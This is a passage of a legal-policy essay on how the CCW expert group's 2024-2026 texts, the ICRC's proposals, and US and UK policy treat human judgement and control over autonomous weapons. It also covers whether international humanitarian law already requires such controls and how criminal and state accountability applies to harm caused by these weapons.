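Control over the environment gets much less attention. A perimeter is mostly a setting on the weapon, and the measures do not require anyone to survey the area, post lookouts, close roads or warn civilians. The general duty of precaution, which the draft repeats, may still require some of these steps.

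The draft's phrase "military objects" is also ambiguous. Additional Protocol I uses "military objectives", which include a civilian farmhouse while troops are using it. The ICRC reads the draft's phrase as covering only military objectives by nature, which would exclude the farmhouse. If the phrase instead means any object that is a military objective at the time, it adds nothing to the rule of distinction.

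The December draft does not require live supervision in every case. Because the deactivation measure uses the words "and/or", a munition without a radio link could satisfy it by self-destructing after two hours, even though nobody could call it off if refugees stopped beside its target. If a state chooses remote deactivation, the draft does not require anyone to watch the target area for a reason to use it.

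The provisions on operators are similarly general. The draft says states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but it does not set a minimum decision time or require the operator to have information other than the weapon's own classification. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had trained on the system and could read its display. Stricter wording on independent information would have addressed their problem more directly.

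States "should" take all these measures, and the list is illustrative. The stricter draft of November 2024 prohibited states from employing autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 this had become a statement that such judgement and control "is needed". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that In den Bosch also moved the concept from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons.

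### Control and human judgement in the September 2026 report

The group's last session began on 31 August 2026. The final closed talks lasted until three in the morning on Saturday 5 September, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended. The official adoption date is still 4 September. In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice for finishing late without missing a deadline, according to a UN transcript of the Friday evening meeting.

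The adopted report refers to "control and human judgement", while earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". "Human" can describe both nouns in the earlier order but only judgement in the new one, so the control could be purely technical. Egypt's delegate objected that a state might claim to comply just by fitting safeguards to the machine. OhmyNews reports that Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted judgement first, while the United States led the states that wanted control first, followed by the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea.

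Ireland and Norway then pressed for an additional sentence, which largely answers Egypt's objection. Whatever form control takes, human beings "need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance" with IHL "and to implement such measures in practice". A timer or a programmed boundary may therefore count as control, but people still have to decide which limits are necessary and make sure they are in place. An officer who approves an attack from a standing template without considering a nearby village would struggle to meet this standard.

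The sentence does not specify when people must exercise this judgement, so they could do so before launch and then leave the weapon unsupervised. Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement do not create new legal standards or require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This is one government's interpretation, but it is consistent with the sentence Ireland and Norway obtained.

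### Which measures survived

In den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week to the committee preparing the treaty's review conference. According to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told delegates that it specifies how control and human judgement are exercised and includes "relevant measures". Some of the December measures can be traced through the final days of negotiation:

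- The measure against systems changing their own mission parameters appears to have survived. On the last evening, Türkiye gave its interpretation of paragraph 36(d), which it reads as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection.
- The limits on targets, duration and area probably survived. On 3 September, In den Bosch described part of the list as essentially the language of the 2023 report with some clarification, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The 2023 report contains these limits.
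- The fate of the deactivation measure and the defined perimeter is less clear. Neither In den Bosch's two presentations nor Türkiye's statement mentions them.
- The restriction to military objects had already disappeared from the draft in July.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also omits earlier references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on changing widely supported provisions.

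These deletions affect the controls that a commander inherits. The December draft required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing weapons, as well as when using them. The July draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

The adopted report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, so the OhmyNews account goes too far in concluding that, without traceability, nobody may have to take responsibility. According to In den Bosch, the report also requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances. This covers some of what predictability was meant to ensure, though it is less demanding for engineers.

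In den Bosch himself removed another paragraph on 3 September. In the December version of that paragraph, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. In den Bosch thought that "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he left the matter for possible future negotiations. Germany, Austria, Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Belgium and Brazil recorded their regret.

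### Which weapons the text covers

The measures apply only to weapons that meet the report's definition. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its purpose or primary function. A sentry gun that can fire by itself would therefore probably be covered even if its manufacturer intended a person to approve each shot. Under this approach, a state could not avoid the rules by adding an approval button to a weapon that also works without it.

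The definition also distinguishes weapons that select targets from weapons that people direct at a "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan's delegate feared that an army could define a group by a data profile, such as wearing a uniform or carrying a weapon, and claim that the definition didn't cover its system even though the system chose whom to attack.

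The report kept the disputed wording, but In den Bosch put a narrower interpretation on record. Under this interpretation, the phrase refers to a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A salvo at one identified line of tanks would therefore fall outside the definition. The definition still applies if those people specify only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, as when a munition searches farmland for any tank of a certain type. A chair's statement carries less weight than agreed text, so another government could still argue for the looser interpretation.

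### The ICRC's two additions

In August the ICRC told states that the July draft was a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but that any treaty would need further provisions. It proposed adding two of these to the draft immediately. One would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", because the status of such objects is less likely to change before the strike.

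The other would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Ottawa Treaty. Like that treaty, it would not ban weapons that respond to vehicles, so the tank-hunting munition would still be allowed even though a tank has a crew. A gun that fires at anyone carrying a rifle would be illegal, even in a street without civilians. The ban would cover how weapons are "designed or used", so an army could not evade it by setting an anti-vehicle weapon to attack people.

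Besides the difficulty of recognising surrender, the ICRC worries that police and other security forces would use such weapons. Human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC also fears that the weapons would spread to criminals and terrorists. The UN human rights office has given a similar warning, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

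Both additions would replace part of the commander's judgement with a fixed rule, which has a military disadvantage. For example, an army could not use an autonomous weapon against an ordinary lorry carrying ammunition, even on an empty road that soldiers had closed to civilians. It would have to select that specific lorry and attack it with another weapon. The September report does not contain the explicit ban on anti-personnel weapons.

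### The November 2026 decision

The report recommended that the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The proposal did not win consensus.

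The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its new mandate is for states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The expert group has two years for this work and can recommend what legal nature the instrument should have, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", A News reports. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

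Estimates of support for binding rules vary because they count different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, puts support at around 100 countries in November. The ICRC cites 163 states in support of a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, approved by a UN General Assembly committee in October. A state that voted for that resolution would not necessarily accept a strict protocol.

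Austria, one of the supporters, argued in September that states need legal clarity because many different national interpretations could undermine the law. It warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Others want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability, because IHL binds states and people, not machines, as In den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

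Russia holds that existing law fully applies and that there is no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control is important for compliance, but wants each state to decide what form the control takes. It also claims that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harmful effects in war. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a basis for a treaty. Its delegate pointed out that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and said that accepting the report's wording did not mean recognising that wording as settled customary law.

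The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and sought flexibility in the wording on human judgement. But in November, diplomats quoted by *The Guardian* said the Americans had looked for an outcome everyone could accept, while they accused Russia of deliberate obstruction.

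The positions of European governments are harder to establish. Antena 3 describes European and NATO states as supporting or being open to a new protocol, but also lists the United Kingdom, France and Germany among opponents of a binding law. Part of the contradiction may arise because a state can be willing to discuss a protocol without wanting it to be binding. In September, the United Kingdom called for a new mandate with broad support but did not ask for a treaty.

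Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They might agree on stricter controls that way, but the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless those countries joined it.

### American and British policy

The American position reflects Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The United States explained to the CCW group in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A person can exercise that judgement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

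The directive is more concrete than the CCW texts about what must happen when a weapon cannot stay within its limits. Under the 2023 version, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Testers also have to check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people or require a person to approve or watch every strike.

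The directive also requires senior department officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. The 2023 version exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. The munition searching farmland for tanks would need approval, while a ship's defensive gun might not. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

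British policy is more explicit that weapon settings can replace live supervision. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its operating parameters. The ministry argues that always requiring live supervision could be an unnecessary constraint, for instance when a ship has to fire at a hypersonic missile faster than a person can react.

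The example is strong because the target is military by nature and has nobody on board, but the policy does not limit the principle to such targets. A planner could also cite the principle for a munition over inhabited farmland, and would then have to show that settings alone were appropriate there.

A national policy can be more effective than a non-binding international text because officials can refuse to approve a weapon that does not meet it. But the same government writes the policy, interprets words such as "appropriate", and can change the wording without consulting anyone else.

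## Whether the law requires these controls or only lawful results

Türkiye says that the agreed wording on control and human judgement adds nothing to existing IHL, and Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Both positions leave open how much control the law already requires. If the law requires users to limit a weapon's settings, manage its surroundings and supervise it, a treaty listing those measures would mostly restate existing duties. If the law requires only lawful results, an army may omit any control it does not need to achieve them.

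The argument that IHL already requires the controls has five steps. Boulanin and colleagues supply most of the material for it, though they do not set it out this way:

1. The rules on targeting bind people, not weapons.
2. They require those people to make judgements about each specific attack.
3. People can make those judgements only if they can foresee and limit the weapon's effects.
4. With an autonomous weapon, they cannot do so without controls on its settings, on its surroundings and through human–machine interaction.
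5. The law therefore requires those controls.

### Software as a form of human control

A 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argues that autonomous control is itself human control, because people write the software that defines the weapon's decision process. On this view, an army that chooses an autonomous weapon over an ordinary one is relying on a decision that someone made and encoded earlier instead of one that someone makes when the weapon is used. The post concludes that users can sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on the software.

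The post usefully corrects talk of machines "deciding" to kill, but its sense of human control would also cover an anti-personnel mine, because an engineer chose the pressure that sets it off. That engineer had no control over whether a farmer would step on it ten years later. The duty to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and a programmer who finished work before the war began normally does neither.

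According to the post, control is meaningful when human or technical measures keep an operation within the law and the commander's intent, though some attacks may need a lot of direct human involvement. One reader asked how programmers could control a weapon that learns. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify the result, but it left open whether new behaviour would require another legal review.

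### Who has to judge, and how early

The second step is more controversial. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac distinguish two readings of IHL. One is that the law regulates only effects, so armed forces may divide the work between people and machines however they like if the results are lawful. The other is that it also requires human beings to evaluate and judge. They find no general answer in IHL about what type and degree of human involvement it requires.

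The experts at the 2019 Stockholm workshop divided along similar lines. The technology-based school thinks better weapons will need less user control, while the limits-based school holds that people must make the judgements. Boulanin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Maya Brehm as an example of the limits-based school, and the ICRC takes the same view.

Their example of the first school is *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), an article by two lawyers at the US Naval War College. It opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and described a possible way to handle proportionality, in which people would set in advance the most civilian harm the weapon may cause when it attacks a certain type of target. Schmitt and Thurnher write that during intense fighting, a limit of one civilian casualty for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable. If destroying a tank would not justify even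 one casualty at that stage of the war, the commander should not use the weapon. Later versions might let people adjust the limit remotely, or might raise it automatically on finding a concentration of tanks, which pose a greater threat than a single tank.

In this scheme, software estimates the harm and compares it with a number. Whoever chose that number made a value judgement, as did the commander who decided that it suited the day's fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher are therefore more cautious than the school of thought in which Boulanin and colleagues place them. They expect people to go on making the subjective judgements the law requires, "at least absent revolutionary change in artificial intelligence capabilities", although people may make them at a different time.

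The scheme is attractive in the case of the refugees who stop to rest beside a tank in an orchard. The distant commander could not see them under the trees, but a limit of one civilian would have saved them if the munition could detect them.

A limit on civilian harm set in advance may not suit a later attack, because military advantage depends on the circumstances of each attack. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that destroying a tank far from the front brings less advantage than destroying one that is firing at friendly troops. A limit chosen in the morning might allow a civilian death in the afternoon for a tank that has run out of fuel and ammunition. They would set the limit very low or make it adjustable. A low limit makes such a mistake less likely, but an adjustable one helps only if somebody learns of the tank's condition in time. If the software raises the limit by itself, it does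 part of the weighing that the ICRC reserves for people, even though a person wrote the formula.

The treaty's wording favours human judgement, since Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide upon attacks, but it does not specify how long before the strike they may make that judgement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the expert group asked states in 2025 whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects its target. The report adopted in September 2026 left that question open. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the word "must" in the adopted report reflects only obligations that each state already has, but this interpretation does not establish what those obligations are.

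A separate disagreement is about what machines will be able to do. *Beyond the Ban*, an article in *The Fletcher Forum*, contrasts "techno-pessimists", who think autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL, with "techno-optimists", who expect them to comply and perhaps to make war less violent. An optimist could still believe that the law requires a person to make the assessment, just as many people would want a human judge to pass sentence even if software could predict the right sentence more reliably.

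### Control through the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, looks for control in the whole process that leads to an attack. For example, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through thick cloud cannot see the target and may know little about it. Other people have selected the target, checked the intelligence, estimated the civilian harm, chosen the warhead and taken legal advice. An observer who considered only what the pilot could see could wrongly conclude that nobody had judged the attack properly.

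This account changes who makes the judgement required by the second step, and it describes large armed forces more accurately than the picture of one person pressing a button. It best suits planned attacks on known targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), object that control at the planning stage is largely unhelpful when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity. The state still owes care to civilians, but none of its agents can influence what happens once the weapon is searching. The planners in the cloud example knew which building the bomb would hit, but even a large planning staff cannot make the same assessment for a strike on a tank that nobody has found yet.

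### Foreseeable effects and reasonable mistakes

The treaty firmly supports the third step because it bans attacks with weapons whose effects users cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC said the similar prohibition in the July 2026 draft put into practice the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so in its view the draft was restating the law on this point.

A sceptic could reply that no commander foresees everything. Schmitt and Thurnher stress that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, of both people and machines. A proportionate attack in which the attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths does not become unlawful because fifteen people die. Things can also go wrong between the launch of an ordinary weapon and its strike. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which may be in the air for a long time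 before it strikes.

This rules out requiring certainty, but the third step requires only reasonable foresight. The cruise missile also differs from a searching munition because the missile's users know where it is going. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves accept that the decision to use an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after a human last programmed it.

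### Machine perception in 2020 and now

The fourth step depends most on technology, and the evidence on it is dated. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues wrote that autonomous systems could beat people at recognising objects only in narrow circumstances, struggled to recognise intent or context, and were easy to trick. They illustrated this with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank on a man who is weighing himself. Computers could detect the smiles but not work out why people were smiling. The example was already eight years old, taken from a 2012 blog post by the computer-vision researcher Andrej Karpathy.

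Publicly available AI models in 2026 can describe such a prank and explain why the onlookers find it funny. They can also answer questions about what people in a picture or video seem to be doing and why. A weapon with similar abilities might detect that a lorry is carrying children and furniture, or that soldiers have put down their rifles. The claim that computers recognise objects but cannot interpret a scene therefore no longer supports the fourth step.

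Interpreting a clear photograph is still easier than finding people under trees through smoke. The largest models run in data centres, so a munition that has lost its radio link can use only a model small enough to run on board. The enemy will also try to deceive it. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini pointed to tests in which learned recognition systems made serious mistakes that a human operator would easily have detected. Newer systems may have different weaknesses, and an opponent may find them before the army using the systems does.

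Better machine perception affects some of the five steps more than others. It does not change whom the law binds, or whether those people need to foresee and limit effects. It matters to the second step only on the effects-based reading, because if the law reserves the judgement for people, a better machine can inform that judgement but not make it.

It matters a great deal to the fourth. Boulanin and colleagues expected autonomy to remain unpredictable however capable the weapon became, and that is true of where and when it will strike. But if a munition dependably held its fire whenever civilians were nearby, its user could foresee that they would be safe without knowing which tank it would find. The user could then justify a larger area or a longer search. Tests that resembled the battlefield would have to show that the munition was this dependable, however, and its sensors would still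 miss some relevant facts. A camera cannot show that the enemy's air defences collapsed an hour ago and that destroying one more radar is now nearly pointless.

Schmitt and Thurnher add an argument from the duty to choose the least harmful means. An autonomous weapon might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives because it has better sensors, or because it can wait before firing when it has no life to protect. In that case, a ban would push armies towards a weapon that harms more civilians. But they say the same duty makes it illegal to use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or seriously endangering its operator.

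### Enough control, or a fixed list

Even if the first four steps are correct, the fifth is too broad. In some waters, for example, the location and target profile of a torpedo-firing mine may make its effects foreseeable enough without any supervision. The law requires feasible precautions in a particular attack, and precautions that are necessary in a harbour may serve no purpose in mid-ocean.

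The technology-based school's reasoning still leads to many of the same controls. Schmitt and Thurnher read the duty to verify targets as requiring attackers to make full use of any sensor that would make identification more reliable. If a reconnaissance drone could first narrow down the enemy's location, the attacker must send it unless the risk to the drone, or the need for it elsewhere, makes that unreasonable. They would judge a commander's decision by how many battlefield features the weapon could evaluate, how accurately it could do so, how quickly the surroundings were changing, and whether the programmed limits suited the place. Lawyers from either school could therefore condemn a ten-day unsupervised search of inhabited farmland.

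The most defensible conclusion is that IHL already requires enough control for users to be reasonably certain that the effects of a particular attack will be lawful. With the weapons in use today, on land where people live, this will usually mean controls on weapon parameters, the environment of use and human–machine interaction. Russia's statement to the review conference's preparatory committee, recorded in a UN transcript, is right to the extent that the law prescribes no fixed list of controls. But a state has not complied if the form of control it chooses leaves its commanders unable to foresee the effects.

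It remains unresolved whether a person must judge an attack even when a machine would reliably cause less harm. Supporters of human judgement can appeal to the Martens Clause of 1899, which provides that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the ICRC takes this to mean that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it. Lawyers disagree about whether such a general clause can prohibit anything by itself. The 2018 blog post suggests that if arguments from human dignity are persuasive, states could recognise a minimum of human involvement as a separate requirement. That would be clearer than trying to derive it from rules about foreseeable harm.

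### When nobody intended the harm

Control also matters after a strike. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation argues that states need the concept of human control to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operations lead to a violation. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon does something that would be a crime if a person had chosen to do it, while the commander, operator, engineers and procurement officials each point to their limited role or to the weapon's unpredictability. Kwik quotes a passage explaining that, because the machine selects targets independently, the people who programmed and deployed it may not have had the knowledge or intent that a conviction requires.

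The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who attacks an orchard with no idea that refugees are in it does neither.

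A commander who knew the odds is a harder case. In the earlier illustration, a munition searching among 200 civilian vehicles had an 87 per cent chance of striking at least one. The court's judges have read "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty, and 87 per cent probably falls short of that. If the commander launches five such missions, the chance of at least one civilian vehicle being struck rises above 99.9 per cent. The judges would then have to decide whether to consider the launches together, and whether knowing that a weapon will make mistakes amounts to directing it against civilians.

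Recklessness, a lower standard, means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. Under Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" attacking civilians is a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury. In its 1987 commentary, the ICRC interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed that interpretation in 2003, when they convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. In the Bemba case in 2009, however, judges at the International Criminal Court held that recklessness does not satisfy Article 30. The commander who accepted an 87 per cent risk might therefore be guilty before one court but not another.

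Command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute has an even lower threshold. Military commanders are liable if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish those crimes. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

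The "forces" in Article 28 are people, because a munition cannot commit a crime. If an operator deliberately draws an autonomous weapon's search area around a refugee camp, and the commander has ignored warnings about that operator, Article 28 could apply because the operator has committed a crime. If the operator draws the wrong area by accident, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The lower threshold therefore does not help in the cases that worry people most, where nobody meant any harm.

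The commander's responsibility does not excuse everyone else. Schmitt and Thurnher note that subordinates must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. An operator who sees a school bus beside the target and deliberately lets the strike continue cannot simply blame the officer who launched the weapon.

A state can be responsible even if no individual had a guilty mind. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must, if the case demands it, pay compensation for violating the Conventions or the Protocol. A victim's government would have to show a breach, but not that a particular soldier intended the harm. If users took every feasible precaution and nobody could have expected the refugees, the state may not have committed a violation either.

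That outcome also occurs with other weapons. No court convicted anyone for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, though in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars without accepting legal liability. Autonomy may make such outcomes more common. The law does not punish reasonable mistakes just because the results are terrible, but an army has a weaker claim that its mistake was reasonable if it could have kept the munition away from the road and chose not to.

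### What records of the controls could prove

Whether a mistake was reasonable depends largely on what people knew and what they could have done. Records of the controls are the obvious evidence of both.

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Target profile, test results and briefing | Whether the commander knew which civilian objects could trigger the weapon |
| Search area, time limit and warhead, with reasons | Whether the users considered foreseeable harm and could have set stricter limits |
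| Reconnaissance, warnings and reports from lookouts | Who the users thought was in the area, and how old that information was |
| Video, alerts and operator commands | Whether a problem became apparent, and who could still have stopped the attack |

In the orchard case, the settings might show that the weapon was set to search for two hours in an area that included the road out of the village. If the file also contains a report, sent before launch, that families were leaving along that road, the commander could hardly claim that their presence was unforeseeable. The report could help establish a breach of the duty to take precautions, and if the commander had read it, it would also be evidence of recklessness. If the file instead contains recent footage of an empty road and shows that a lookout reported nothing, it supports the commander's defence. If a recording shows the refugees arriving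 ten minutes before the strike, attention would shift to the operator's conduct and to whether the recall command worked.

Records cannot establish intent if nobody had it, and a logged approval does not prove that the operator examined the target. Keeping records may also tempt commanders to avoid collecting awkward information. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets discourages this, as does the "should have known" standard in Article 28, which applies when a subordinate has committed a crime.

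Missing records have different consequences in different courts. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so a lost log may help the accused. A court judging a state can be more flexible about proof. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. Because Albania controlled the area and outsiders could hardly obtain direct proof, the court relied on circumstantial evidence. It concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.
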